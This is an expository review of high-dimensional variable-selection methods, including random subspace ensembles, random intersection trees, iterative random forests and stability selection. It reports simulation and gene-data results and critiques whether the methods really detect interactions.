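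Using two rounds can greatly reduce the number of subsets needed. Suppose there are 100,000 variables, D = 10, and two signals, one detectable alone and the other detectable only together with the first. Leaving constants aside, a single round needs about 100 million subsets per group, while two rounds need 10,000 in the first and about 1 million in the second. As with chains, this reduction depends on the first round finding the signal that is detectable alone.

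### A signal with no correlation

Tian and Feng compared RaSE with other ways of ranking variables on several artificial problems. When p is very large, the usual approach is marginal screening, which scores each variable on its own. *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2008) introduced the best-known version, which ranks the variables by the size of their correlation with the response and passes the top ones to a more careful method such as the lasso.

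Fan and Lv also designed a problem to show where it fails. The response is

y = 5X₁ + 5X₂ + 5X₃ − 15√0.5 X₄ + noise

All the variables are normal with variance 1. Any two have correlation 0.5, except that X₄ has correlation √0.5, about 0.71, with every other variable. The covariance of X₄ with y is therefore 3 × 5√0.5 − 15√0.5 = 0. The first three variables tend to be high when X₄ is high, and their positive effects exactly cancel the negative effect of X₄. The covariance of each irrelevant variable with y is also zero (3 × 5 × 0.5 − 15 × 0.5 = 0), so marginal screening cannot distinguish X₄ from the irrelevant variables.

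In this problem, y is a weighted sum with no interactions. X₄ matters only in combination because its correlations with the other signals hide its effect. A linear model that already contains some of those signals can reveal it.

Fan and Lv's own remedy was to screen repeatedly. Their iterative method selects a few variables, fits a model with them, then ranks the remaining variables by their correlation with the residuals, the part of the response the model doesn't explain. In 200 simulated data sets with 1,000 variables, the iterative method always kept all four signals, while marginal screening and the lasso never kept all four, whether there were 20, 50 or 70 observations.

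Tian and Feng used 200 data sets, each with 100 observations and 1,000 variables, and counted how many top-ranked variables were needed to include all four signals. The best possible count is 4. The median was 397 for marginal screening and 15 for a version of the iterative method with two screening steps. For RaSE they used BIC as the criterion, which measures how badly a linear model fits and adds a penalty for each variable. Its median was 37, which fell to 4 after one iteration. In the worst one in twenty runs, plain RaSE needed at least 650 variables, compared with at least 55 after one iteration.

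The theory predicts that plain RaSE will perform poorly here. X₄ has detection complexity 2 and D was 10, so B₂ needs to be of the order of (1,000/10)² = 10,000, but Tian and Feng used 2,000. When they raised B₂ to 10,000 or more, plain RaSE also recovered the signals well. Changing B₁ made little difference once B₂ was large.

A single iteration did so much because the variables and the response are jointly normal. Composition therefore holds, so at least one of the relevant variables must be correlated with y on its own. X₁, X₂ and X₃ each have some correlation with y, so a first round can find them. A second round that frequently draws these three will then try X₄ together with them.

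RaSE needed more computation than the methods it beat. Marginal screening took 0.01 seconds per data set and the iterative method took 0.7 seconds, each on one processor core. RaSE with BIC took two seconds on 40 cores, or four with an iteration. With one nonlinear criterion and an iteration, RaSE took five minutes.

### Interactions and the choice of criterion

Four other problems show how much the results depend on the criterion. The nearest-neighbour criterion predicts each case from the five most similar cases and measures the error. Each entry in the table is again the median number of top-ranked variables needed to include all the signals. The first column repeats the problem just described.

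| Ranking method | Hidden linear signal | Two clusters | Two pairwise interactions | Four-way interaction | Exclusive-or clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal correlation | 397 | 105 | 1,370 | 709 | 1,414 |
| Iterative marginal screening | 15 | 1,415 | 1,482 | 810 | 1,470 |
| RaSE, BIC | 37 | 1,514 | 1,619 | 825 | 1,487 |
| RaSE, BIC, one iteration | 4 | 1,507 | 1,550 | 824 | 1,360 |
| RaSE, nearest neighbours | 233 | 6 | 168 | 68 | 5 |
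| RaSE, nearest neighbours, one iteration | 422 | 5 | 8 | 51 | 2 |
| Best possible | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| All variables | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In the "two clusters" problem, y depends on the sum of five variables. Each observation belongs to one of two clusters, and the recorded values of all 2,000 variables are 3 higher in one cluster and 3 lower in the other, with no effect on y. This shift is much larger than the ordinary variation and blurs the relation between each variable and y. RaSE with BIC, a linear criterion, did worse than simple marginal screening, even though y depends on a sum. The shift hardly affects the nearest-neighbour criterion, because the most similar cases almost always come from the same cluster and so are shifted equally. RaSE with this criterion usually needed five or six variables, although one run in twenty needed at least 1,190 without iteration.

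The next problem has 200 observations and two interactions. One is the product x₁x₂. In the other, x₂₂ affects the response only when x₁₂ is negative. The linear criteria failed. The nearest-neighbour criterion needed a median of eight variables after one iteration, and a support vector machine, another flexible nonlinear method, needed five.

Yet a method that looks at one variable at a time also did well. It uses the covariate information number, which does not assume a linear relation. Its median was also eight, and in a quarter of runs it needed at least 55 variables, compared with at least 125 for nearest neighbours. It can work because a variable in an interaction may still be relevant on its own. When x₁ is far from zero, the product x₁x₂ varies more, so x₁ alone gives some information about how widely y will vary. x₁ can therefore have degree zero even when its correlation with y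 is zero. Finding such variables depends less on random subsets than on a measure that can detect nonlinear relations.

The four-way interaction was harder for every method. Here x₁ has its own effect, and the other three signals enter only through products with x₁, including one term that involves all four. With 300 observations, the nearest-neighbour criterion needed a median of 51 variables after an iteration, and a quarter of runs needed at least 446. A method designed to find interactions through distance correlation, a measure of general dependence, needed a median of 68 but fewer in the bad runs.

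The last problem is a continuous version of the exclusive-or. Cases of one class cluster around (2, 2) and (−2, −2) in the first two variables, and cases of the other class around (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Neither variable alone is related to the class, and the other 1,998 variables are noise. The nearest-neighbour criterion ranked both of the first two variables in the top five in half the runs. After one iteration, they were almost always the top two.

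Tian and Feng's method can find both signals with far fewer subsets than the formula for B₂ suggests. They had 200 observations and set D to the square root of that, rounded down to 14. The formula then gives about 20,000 subsets per group, but they used 2,840. With subset sizes from 1 to 14, the chance that a subset contains both signals is about 1 in 61,500, so about nine of the 568,000 subsets in the 200 groups contain the pair. If those nine are kept, each signal appears in about nine of the 200 kept subsets, whereas a typical irrelevant variable appears in about one. The formula gives the number of subsets needed for signals to appear in a substantial share of the kept subsets, but to rank above the irrelevant variables, they only have to appear more often. A second round can then draw the pair far more often.

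In this problem, a marginal method called SIRS also ranked the two variables first nearly every time, which is odd because neither has any marginal relation to the class. The reason may be that they have five times the variance of the others.

A random subset is much less likely to contain the whole group when the group is larger. If four variables determined the class through an odd-or-even rule, one of the same 568,000 subsets would contain all four less than once in 5,000 runs of the entire procedure. Iteration could not help, because later rounds would have no useful results from the first to build on.

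A poor first round can do harm, because the next round draws the wrongly favoured variables more often. The nearest-neighbour criterion was a bad choice for the hidden linear signal, and one iteration raised its median from 233 variables to 422. But the best 5% of runs improved, from 22 variables or fewer to six or fewer. Tian and Feng call the iterative version "very aggressive" for this reason.

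### Real data

With real data nobody knows the right variables, so Tian and Feng checked whether the selected ones predict well. One data set had 2,000 gene measurements for 62 people, 40 with colon cancer and 22 healthy. They selected genes using 90% of the people, fitted a model with those genes, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this 200 times. The lasso misclassified 17.9% of test cases when it could use all the genes, 16.3% after marginal screening, and 11.9% after RaSE with BIC. With a stricter form of BIC, the error after RaSE was 30.8%. Each test set had only about six people, so the error varied widely between repetitions. On a second data set, which relates 5,000 genes to the activity of another gene in the eyes of 120 rats, RaSE with BIC and marginal screening predicted about equally well.

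Good prediction is also weak evidence that a method has found the right variables. *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets* (2025) trained random forests on small random subsets of the genes in one lung cancer data set and tested them on another. Even very small random subsets could match the performance of all the genes. When so many subsets predict about equally well, small chance differences can determine which one RaSE keeps. A gene can also be useful for prediction even when other genes could easily replace it.

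### Learning how often to draw each variable

The iterative version of RaSE adjusts its drawing probabilities in one or a few large steps, whereas *Optimizing Model-Agnostic Random Subspace Ensembles* (Huynh-Thu and Geurts, 2021) adjusts them gradually. Each variable j enters a subset independently with probability αⱼ. The method trains a set of models on such subsets and computes how a small change in each αⱼ would affect the error of their average prediction. It then moves all the probabilities slightly in the direction that reduces the error. To save time, it reuses the trained models for several steps, giving more weight to those whose subsets have become more likely. The final probabilities serve as importance scores.

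The change in variable j's probability depends on how the predictions of models that have j differ, on average, from those of models that lack it. For the two coins, a model with only one of them predicts no better than a model with neither. Adding coin a therefore changes the prediction only in models that have coin b, so the average difference is proportional to b's probability. If b is in one subset out of 100, the signal for raising a's probability is 100 times weaker than if b were in every subset. The original count still applies, although once the two probabilities begin to rise, each makes the other rise faster.

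On simulated problems the gradual method performed about as well as RaSE with much less training. It needed at most 320,000 models for a whole run, whereas RaSE trained 500,000 in every iteration. Huynh-Thu and Geurts also tried both methods on five simulated gene networks, where the true links are known, to find which of 100 genes regulate which others. A perfect ranking of the possible links scores 1 and a random one scores 0.02. RaSE scored between 0.07 and 0.16, and an established method that uses random forests scored between 0.15 and 0.25. The gradual method reached 0.27 on one network, with a penalty that favours networks with few regulators. Huynh-Thu and Geurts suggest that RaSE did worst because it has no such penalty and so used too many candidate regulators in each model.

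*Conjunction Subspaces Test for Conformal and Selective Classification* (2024) still used these two methods as its state-of-the-art examples of random subspace ensembles. *Random Subset Averaging* (2025) returns to Ho's original aim of better prediction. It forecasts outcomes from many correlated variables by including or leaving out each variable at random and combining the resulting models in two rounds of weighting.

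## Can a subset ensemble say which variables interact?

RaSE and similar methods rank single variables. A high selection frequency can suggest that a variable belongs to some interaction, but it does not identify the other variables involved. For example, suppose a, b, c and d are coin flips and y = (a XOR b) + (c XOR d). All four variables will have high selection frequencies, and the frequencies would be the same if y were (a XOR c) + (b XOR d).

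Counting how often two variables appear together in the kept subsets would favour the right pairs here, but it does not show in general that two variables interact. When y = a + b, a subset with both coins predicts better than a subset with one, so the coins often appear together even though they do not interact. Showing an interaction requires comparing the joint effect of two variables with the sum of their separate effects.

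### Random intersection trees

Most searches build a group by adding one variable at a time, which works only if the smaller groups are already informative. *Random Intersection Trees* (Shah and Meinshausen, 2013) instead starts with a very large group and removes variables from it. The method needs yes-or-no variables and two classes. In a collection of news reports, for instance, each variable could record whether a certain word is present, and class 1 could be the reports about sport. The method looks for patterns, which are groups of variables that are all present together in at least a share θ₁ of class 1 and at most a smaller share θ₀ of class 0.

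1. Draw an observation from class 1 and list all the variables present in it. This list is the root of a tree.
2. Give the root several children. For each child, draw another observation from class 1 and keep only the variables that are present in it as well.
3. Continue in the same way from each child until the tree has reached a chosen depth.
4. Grow many trees and collect the lists at the bottom.
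5. Keep the lists that are rare enough in class 0.

Removing variables from a list can never make the list less common in class 0, so a faster version of the algorithm abandons a branch as soon as its list is too common in that class.

Suppose each observation consists of 10,000 fair coin tosses, and it belongs to class 1 if the first two coins match. These two coins show heads together in half of class 1, as often as any single coin does. Each tree has two children per node and 14 observations along each branch. An irrelevant coin stays on a branch's list to the end with probability 1 in 16,384, so the final list has fewer than one irrelevant coin on average. The pair has the same chance on any one branch, but each tree has 8,192 branches, and about one tree in nine ends with the pair on at least one list. With 27 trees, the chance of finding the pair is about 95%.

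The tree structure means this requires little computation. At each level the number of lists doubles but their length halves, so each level takes about 10,000 look-ups and 27 trees take about 3.5 million. A brute-force search would check 50 million pairs, each against many observations.

Random subsets need about (p/q)^k draws to include a group of k variables. For random intersection trees, the cost depends on how common the pattern is, and the size of the group matters only through that. If the irrelevant variables are independent of the pattern, Shah and Meinshausen prove that the cost grows roughly as p^τ, where

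τ = log θ₁ / log δ

and δ is the share of class 1 that contains the most common single variable. In the coin example both shares are ½, so τ = 1. If the pattern is only as common as two unrelated variables would be by chance, then θ₁ = δ² and τ = 2, which is no better than trying every pair.

They tested the method on the final positions of won games of tic-tac-toe. Eighteen yes-or-no variables recorded which squares each player held, and there are 16 winning patterns, eight lines for each player. After they added 100 noise variables, all 16 were among the 40 patterns that the method found most often. A simple classifier built from the patterns made no errors even with 400 noise variables. A random forest also made no errors until there were about 100 noise variables, and its importance scores easily separated the squares from the noise. But the squares all had roughly equal scores, so the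 scores did not show which squares formed winning lines together.

A pattern can meet the condition on θ₁ and θ₀ without being an interaction. Suppose two words each appear in 80% of class 1 and 20% of class 0, independently within each class, and the classes are equally large. The pair appears in 64% of class 1 and 4% of class 0, so the method would probably report it. Yet the probability of class 1 is 6% with neither word, 50% with one and 94% with both. Each word adds 44 percentage points to that probability, whether or not the other is present. The method finds combinations that distinguish the classes, including some whose effects are the sum of each word's separate effect.

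It is also awkward to use on continuous measurements such as yield stress. Shah and Meinshausen suggest recording whether each value exceeds various thresholds. *The xyz algorithm for fast interaction search in high-dimensional data* (2016) notes that it is unclear how to extend the approach to continuous data or to build it into a regression.

### Iterative random forests

A random forest chooses thresholds as it grows. Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017), in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, used this to apply random intersection trees to continuous data. Their method is known as iRF:

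1. Train a random forest and compute each variable's importance from the splits that use it. Train another forest that draws its candidate variables with probabilities proportional to these importances, and repeat K times in all.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the data and train a forest on it with the final probabilities. For every observation and every tree, list the variables on the path from the root to the observation's leaf.
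3. Run random intersection trees on the lists whose leaves predict the class of interest. This finds groups of variables that often share a path.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for B bootstrap samples. A group's stability score is the share of samples in which it turns up.

Basu and colleagues used between 10 and 30 bootstrap samples and chose K by cross-validation. Step 1 resembles the iterative version of RaSE.

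The repetition made a large difference in simulations. In one set, the response depended on four of 50 variables through an "and", an "or" or an odd-or-even rule. An ordinary forest never found the full group of four. After four or five rounds with enough observations, the right group was always the most stable of its size. In some harder tests, iRF recovered an odd-or-even rule on eight of 100 variables from 5,000 observations.

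That last result was possible because each variable exceeded its threshold only about 15% of the time, so knowing one of them shifts the chance of an odd count by about nine percentage points before any noise. If the variables had been like fair coins, an odd-or-even rule would have given a forest nothing to start from. Basu and colleagues found that iRF first identifies the variables that are useful alone and then builds the interaction around them. They expect it to do worse when p is much larger than n and no member of the group is informative by itself. When they generated some of the responses with an "and" rule and the rest with an odd-or-even rule, iRF also failed to recover one rule if the other clearly dominated.

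Their main application was to fruit fly embryos. iRF used measurements of proteins on DNA to predict which of 7,809 stretches of DNA switch on genes at an early stage. It found 20 pairs of DNA-binding proteins with stability scores above 0.5, and earlier studies had already reported 16 of them. This is encouraging, but biologists have studied these proteins for decades, so the 80% would mean more if compared with the percentage already reported among pairs that iRF did not select. Basu and colleagues also counted a pair as reported if one protein regulates the other, or if joint binding is associated with higher activity of other genes. Neither implies that the pair's combined effect differs from the sum of the two proteins' separate effects.

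Better evidence comes from a plot that Basu and colleagues made for three of the proteins, Krüppel, Giant and Zelda, using data kept out of training. Fewer than 10% of the stretches were active where there was little Krüppel, whatever the levels of Giant and Zelda. Where there was more Krüppel, the share rose as high as 60% when Giant and Zelda were both plentiful. The effect of Giant and Zelda therefore depends on Krüppel, as an interaction requires. The stability score alone would not have shown this, and Basu and colleagues acknowledge that iRF does not distinguish additive from non-additive effects.

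### When a forest's paths reveal interactions

Behr, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests*, worked out conditions under which shared paths do identify interactions. They assume that the average response has the form

E(y | X) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ Πₖ 1(Xₖ ≤ γₖ)

where each product runs over the variables in group j, and 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Some conditions may use ≥ instead. Each group is an "and" rule: it adds βⱼ to the response only if all of its variables are on the right side of their thresholds. Biologists often see such thresholds in the control of genes.

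Prevalence measures how often variables share a path in the forest's trees. A path starts at the root of a random tree and goes left or right at each split according to a fair coin toss. The path's record lists each variable it splits on and whether it took the low or high side, leaving out splits that hardly reduce the variation in the response. The prevalence of a set, such as "X₁ low and X₂ low", is the probability that the record contains every member of the set. Each member requires a coin toss to land the right way, so a set of m members has a prevalence of at most 1/2^m.

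The table compares two rules for a pair of variables, with unlimited data and thresholds at the midpoint. Under the "and" rule, y is 1 if both variables are low and 0 otherwise. Under the "sum" rule, y is the number of low variables, so the variables do not interact.

| Set | Upper limit | Prevalence, "and" rule | Prevalence, "sum" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ low | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| X₁ low and X₂ low | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
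| X₁ low and X₂ high | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The pair "X₁ low and X₂ low" has the same prevalence under both rules, so its frequency cannot show whether the variables interact. The prevalence of X₁ alone does differ between the rules. Under the "and" rule, half of the trees split on X₂ first. If the path then goes to the high side, y is certain to be 0, so the path ends before it reaches X₁. Under the "sum" rule, every path needs both variables, so the prevalence of X₁ reaches its limit whichever way the path goes at X₂.

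Behr and colleagues prove that this holds in general. As the amount of data grows, a set reaches its limit only if it is one of the model's groups or a union of several. The groups are the sets that reach their limit and contain no smaller set that does. LSSFind, an algorithm that searches for such sets, therefore finds the right groups with a probability that approaches 1. The allowed range for its cut-off does not depend on effect sizes.

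The proof assumes that the variables are independent, that no variable belongs to two groups, and that the number of relevant variables stays fixed while n grows faster than log p. The number of candidates at each split must also be a constant fraction of p. If all variables were candidates at every split, every tree would split on the strongest one first, and that variable would reach its limit of 1/2 even if it acted only as part of a group. With very few candidates, a tree can run out of data before the relevant variables have been candidates. When few variables matter, the theory favours using about half of all variables as candidates, rather than the usual third.

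These assumptions exclude the exclusive-or. A rule that gives 1 when both variables are low or both are high uses each variable in two groups. It also equals 1 minus the sum of the two opposite "and" rules, so the data cannot determine which groups are the true ones. Every variable that the theorem covers is marginally relevant. Under the "and" rule in the table, for example, y averages ½ when X₁ is low and 0 when it is high. The theorem therefore shows how to sort variables that help predict y on their own into the right groups, but it does not help with variables that are useless until their partners are known.

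Large groups remain difficult to recover even when the data follow the model, because a group of m variables requires well over 2^m observations and well over 2^m independent paths. In simulations with 20 variables and 1,000 observations, LSSFind almost always recovered a single group of two, three or four. It usually recovered two groups of two, but almost never two groups of three or four. Results were also worse when variables were strongly correlated or groups overlapped.

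LSSFind is a simplified relative of iRF. Behr and colleagues found that iRF was better at identifying which variables take part in interactions when there were several groups, each with several variables. But LSSFind did better when they gave credit only for exactly the right groups.

### Random triples of material properties

Bo and colleagues searched for interactions in an engineering problem. They wanted to know which of 41 material properties determine how much energy a layered plate of aluminium and glass fibre absorbs as it bends and breaks. A computer simulation of the plate takes about three hours per run, so they had only 200 runs. Their model is a sum of functions of three variables each, which they built up as follows:

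1. Start with a model that always predicts the average.
2. Draw three of the 41 properties at random.
3. Fit a support vector regression, a method that ignores small errors and penalises large coefficients, to predict the current model's residuals from these three properties.
4. Add the result to the model and measure the error by five-fold cross-validation. If the error is more than 1% below the best so far, keep the triple. Otherwise discard it.
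5. Stop if the draw lowered the error by less than 0.001%, and otherwise return to step 2. A limit of 10,000 draws prevents endless searches.

On the full data, the method kept eight triples, which Bo and colleagues call "critical subspaces". The left column shows the properties they had also found important individually. The codes stand for types of glass fabric.

| Individually important | Other members of the triple |
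|---|---|
| Tensile strength of 7781 layers | Tensile strength of 1800 layers; mixed-mode fracture parameter of the resin at the metal |
| Shear-direction stress limit of the resin between layers | Normal stress limit of the resin at the metal; stiffness of 1200 layers |
| Yield stress of the aluminium | Fracture toughness of 1800 layers; Poisson's ratio of the aluminium |
| Stiffness of the aluminium | Shear yield stress of the layers; fracture toughness of 1800 layers |
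| Stiffness of the aluminium; shear fracture energy of the resin between layers | Normal stress limit of the resin at the metal |
| Shear-direction stress limit of the resin between layers | Shear strength of the resin in the layers; strength coefficient of the aluminium |
| Stiffness and strain hardening exponent of the aluminium | Stiffness of 7500 layers |
| Fracture toughness of 1200 layers; shear fracture energy of the resin between layers | Poisson's ratio of 7500 layers |

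Three of the triples contain two individually important properties, and Bo and colleagues conclude that these three pairs interact significantly. They assume for this that interactions between important variables are more significant than others. They also offer the prediction errors as support:

| Method | Average error | Standard deviation over five folds |
|---|---|---|
| Random triples, simpler tuning formula | 11.64 | 0.94 |
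| Partial least squares | 11.89 | 1.15 |
| Ridge regression | 11.98 | 1.20 |
| Random triples, fuller tuning formula | 11.99 | 1.12 |
| One variable at a time | 12.28 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 12.61 | 1.05 |
| Random forest | 14.70 | 3.00 |

The argument is that triples can capture interactions and single variables cannot, so the drop from 12.28 to 11.64 suggests that some interactions are real. The drop is smaller than the typical variation between folds. A more basic problem is that the model with triples has no interactions in it. A support vector regression compares two observations u and v through a kernel, which here has the form

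K(u, v) = (γ u·v + δ)^d

where u·v is the sum of the products of their values on the three properties. With d = 2 the fitted function could include products of different properties. But Bo and colleagues found that d = 1 and δ = 0 worked best, and with γ = 1/3 this leaves K(u, v) = u·v/3. Each fitted function is then a weighted sum of its three properties plus a constant, and the whole model is a weighted sum of the 18 properties in the table. In such a model, making the aluminium stiffer changes the predicted energy by the same amount whatever the resin is like.

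The lower error must therefore have another cause, possibly the acceptance rule. Under that rule, a weak property that would never lower the error by 1% on its own can enter the model in a triple with a strong one. The other results also show little sign of interactions detectable in 200 runs, since the linear methods did well and the random forest, which can fit interactions, did badly.

The search also leaves most combinations untried. There are 10,660 possible triples, and 39 of them contain any given pair, so a pair comes up about once in 273 draws. It takes about 820 draws to have a 95% chance of trying it. But the search stops at the first draw that fails to lower the error by 0.001%. If one draw in ten fails, the average search lasts ten draws and tries at most 30 of the 820 possible pairs. For the search to average 273 draws, no more than one draw in 273 could fail. The search reached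 the limit of 10,000 draws in only one of the nine settings that Bo and colleagues tried. A pair's absence from the eight triples is therefore almost no evidence about whether the two variables interact, and another sequence of random draws could have produced other triples. Three properties that were in the models for all five folds are missing from the model for the full data.

Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot validate if any combination between all variables in a subspace is significant". In the abstract of the 2023 published version, they claim better prediction and better selection of important variables, but not better detection of interactions. Bo's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Feature Interaction Selection for High-Dimensional Experimental Data*, still treats a selected triple as a sign of significant interactions. It also introduces a successor method that adds hypothesis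 tests and removes unneeded variables from each subset. Removing these variables is an improvement, but a variable with a purely additive effect would remain because it also improves prediction.

*Reduced-Dimension Surrogate Modeling to Characterize the Damage Tolerance of Composite/Metal Structures* (2023) provides better evidence of an interaction in this plate. Arndt, Crusenberry and colleagues studied the same structure and 41 properties, but modelled the energy from each of five kinds of damage separately and added the results. One kind, in which the glass fibre layers come away from the metal, occurs only in a small part of the range of possible materials. To model it, they needed a function that switches it on or off according to the most influential properties. The effect of one property can then depend on whether the others allow the damage to start, which no weighted sum can express.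 They found this by separating the physical mechanisms, without drawing random subsets.

### Testing an interaction directly

One way to test whether two variables interact is to fit two models to them. The first has the additive form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), and the second can be any function f(x₁, x₂). If the second predicts new data better by more than chance would explain, the variables interact. The additive model must be able to fit curves in each variable as flexibly as the joint model. If it could fit only straight lines, a curved effect of a single variable might look like an interaction. The pair must also be chosen without using the test data, because a search through thousands of combinations will find some that fit well by luck.

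Behr and colleagues describe a formal test by Mentch and Hooker that uses random forest predictions to check whether an effect is additive. It assumes a smooth response and tests one candidate at a time. RuleFit, an older tree-based method, compares the data with artificial data that contain no interactions. Basu and colleagues found that RuleFit's running time rose steeply with the number of variables, even though it considered groups of at most three, while iRF's rose in proportion to the number of variables. This suggests using a fast method such as iRF to propose a few groups, then testing those groups on fresh data.

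Whether variables interact depends on the scale of the response. If y is the product of two positive variables, they interact in their effect on y but not on log y, which is the sum of their logarithms. Behr and colleagues point out that any function of p variables can be written as g(h₁(x₁) + … + hₚ(xₚ)) if g and the hⱼ may have jumps. The analyst therefore has to fix the scale before asking whether variables interact.

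An analyst who can set the variables can run an experiment instead. Choose a low and a high value for each of two variables, hold everything else fixed, and calculate

y(high, high) − y(high, low) − y(low, high) + y(low, low)

If the effects are additive, the result is zero apart from noise. For the exclusive-or of two coins, it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The same calculation works on a trained model by masking two of its inputs separately and together.

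This test would be feasible for the plate. The eight triples contain 24 pairs of properties, and testing them all takes 43 runs: one baseline, 18 that each change one property, and 24 that each change two. These runs would take between five and six days of computing, compared with 25 days for the original 200. The results would apply only near the chosen baseline, though. If the layers stay attached to the metal in all 43 runs, the interaction that Arndt and colleagues found would not show up, so the analyst should repeat the test from several different baselines.

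## How does stability selection limit false discoveries?

Under two assumptions, a simple formula bounds the average number of irrelevant variables that stability selection keeps. RaSE ranks variables by how often they are selected, and iRF scores groups of variables by how often they appear, but neither limits how many of the results are false.

### The procedure and its bound

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, proposed the procedure as an addition to existing methods. With the lasso as the base method it works as follows:

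1. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso on them with a range of penalties λ, and record which variables it selects at each penalty.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with new random halves, about 100 times in all.
4. For each variable and each penalty, compute the selection frequency.
5. Keep every variable whose frequency reaches a threshold π at some penalty in the range.

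When p exceeds n, 100 runs on half the data take about as much computation as 25 runs on all of it, or about three times as much as choosing λ by ten-fold cross-validation.

Let V be the number of irrelevant variables that the procedure keeps. Let q now stand for the average number of variables that one run selects, counting a variable if the lasso picks it at any penalty in the range. For thresholds above ½, the bound is

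E[V] ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With p = 1,000 variables, q = 20 and π = 0.9, the bound is 400/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5, so the procedure would keep on average at most one irrelevant variable for every two data sets of the same kind. Lowering the threshold π to 0.6 raises the bound to 2, and doubling q quadruples the bound.

The bound holds for any number of observations, which is unusual in this field, where many guarantees apply only as the data grow without limit. It also doesn't depend on how noisy the response is. But it limits the average number of false selections rather than their proportion, so an average of 0.5 is much more serious in a list of two variables than in a list of 20. The bound also doesn't limit how many relevant variables the procedure misses.

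### Why the bound holds

Stability selection gets most of its protection against false discoveries from squaring the chance that one run selects an irrelevant variable. Under the two assumptions, a run on half the data selects any given irrelevant variable with probability at most q/p, which is 2% in the example. Two halves with no observations in common are independent samples, so the chance that the lasso selects the variable on both is at most (q/p)², or 0.04%.

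If a variable is selected in 90% of the halves, it is missed in 10%. Each split has two halves, so at most 20% of the splits contain a half where the variable is missed. It is therefore selected in both halves in at least 80% of the splits. In general, a variable with selection frequency π across the halves is selected in both halves of at least a share 2π − 1 of the splits.

An irrelevant variable can thus pass the threshold only if its share of double selections is at least 0.8. Averaged over data sets, that share is at most 0.0004. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages m reaches the level t with probability at most m/t, so the variable passes with probability at most 0.0004/0.8 = 0.0005. There are at most 1,000 irrelevant variables, so the expected number that pass is at most 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5.

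### The two assumptions

One assumption is that the base method is no worse than random guessing, meaning that it selects at least as large a share of the relevant variables as of the irrelevant ones. The irrelevant variables then have, on average, at most a q/p chance of being selected. The other assumption is exchangeability, which makes all irrelevant variables equally likely to be selected, so the q/p limit applies to each of them. The proof needs this individual limit because it squares each variable's chance. For exchangeability to hold, all irrelevant variables should, for example, have the same correlation with the relevant ones, as Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2018) explain in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*.

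Real data rarely satisfy that. Suppose the lasso selects 20 of 1,000 variables on every half: the ten relevant ones, five irrelevant ones that closely track them, and five others at random. This is much better than guessing. But the five trackers have a frequency of 1 and pass any threshold, so E[V] is at least 5, where the formula promises 0.5. More runs would not help. Stability selection removes variables that the lasso picked because of chance features of one sample, and it keeps those that the lasso picks wrongly on every sample. (The next section takes up correlated variables.)

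Meinshausen and Bühlmann call exchangeability "perhaps stronger than one would wish", but saw no way to get equally general control without something similar.

Neither assumption requires the base method to be good at finding relevant variables. If the response is the exclusive-or of two fair coin flips, a lasso without product terms selects the flips about as often as any irrelevant variable. This matches random guessing, so the bound still applies, but the flips will almost never pass the threshold.

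### Tests on gene data

Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrated the method on 115 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, each with the activity of 4,088 genes and the rate at which the bacteria produced vitamin B2. They picked six genes at random from the 200 most strongly associated with that rate. They then shuffled the values of all the other genes across the samples, so that they knew those genes were irrelevant.

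In a single run of the lasso, three of the six unshuffled genes stood out, and the other three were hidden among the shuffled ones. With the penalty chosen by cross-validation, the lasso selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to reach high selection frequencies were all unshuffled.

This test was easier than real gene selection because irrelevant genes could correlate with relevant ones only by chance. The shuffling applied the same permutation to all 4,082 irrelevant genes, which preserved the correlations among them but broke their correlations with the six relevant genes.

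In a second test, Meinshausen and Bühlmann kept those correlations by using the variables of two real data sets unchanged, and simulated responses that depended on between one and 12 of them. They ran each of 72 settings 20 times, with π = 0.6 and q = √(0.8p). They give the limit as 2.5 false selections, although their formula gives 4 for these values. The average number of false selections stayed close to the target and was far lower than for the cross-validated lasso, while stability selection found almost as many relevant variables. Exchangeability very probably failed in both data sets, so the bound seems to have some slack when violations are moderate.

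### The randomised lasso

The lasso's penalty on coefficients can make it select an irrelevant variable on every half of the data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann give an example in which y = X₁ + X₂ + noise. X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated, and X₃ has correlation ρ with each of them but no effect of its own. Raising the coefficient of X₃ by 1 changes the fit in much the same way as raising those of X₁ and X₂ by ρ each. The first change adds λ to the penalty, and the second adds 2ρλ. If ρ is above ½, using X₃ adds less to the penalty, so the lasso always includes it, however many observations there are. The irrepresentable condition requires that no irrelevant variable have this kind of advantage, and it is nearly necessary for the lasso to find exactly the right variables.

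The randomised lasso gives each variable a random price. It minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|/Wⱼ

where each Wⱼ is either 1 or a smaller number α, chosen at random in every run. Suppose that α = 0.2, so that a low Wⱼ raises the price fivefold, that this happens with probability ½, and that ρ = 0.6. Leaving noise aside, the lasso now includes X₃ only if its price is below 0.6 times the sum of the other two prices. If X₃ costs 1, that is always true. If it costs 5, it is true only when both of the others also cost 5. X₃ therefore appears in about five runs out of eight, while X₁ and X₂ appear in nearly all of them, and a threshold of 0.9 separates them.

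Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that this works in general for linear models with normal noise, even where the irrepresentable condition fails. If the threshold is high enough, then with probability approaching 1 the procedure keeps no irrelevant variables and keeps every relevant variable whose coefficient is large enough. Too high a penalty makes the procedure miss relevant variables, but doesn't make it keep irrelevant ones. The theorem replaces the irrepresentable condition with a weaker one, which rules out near-redundancy within groups of variables of limited size. With ten relevant variables, the condition covers groups of more than 100.

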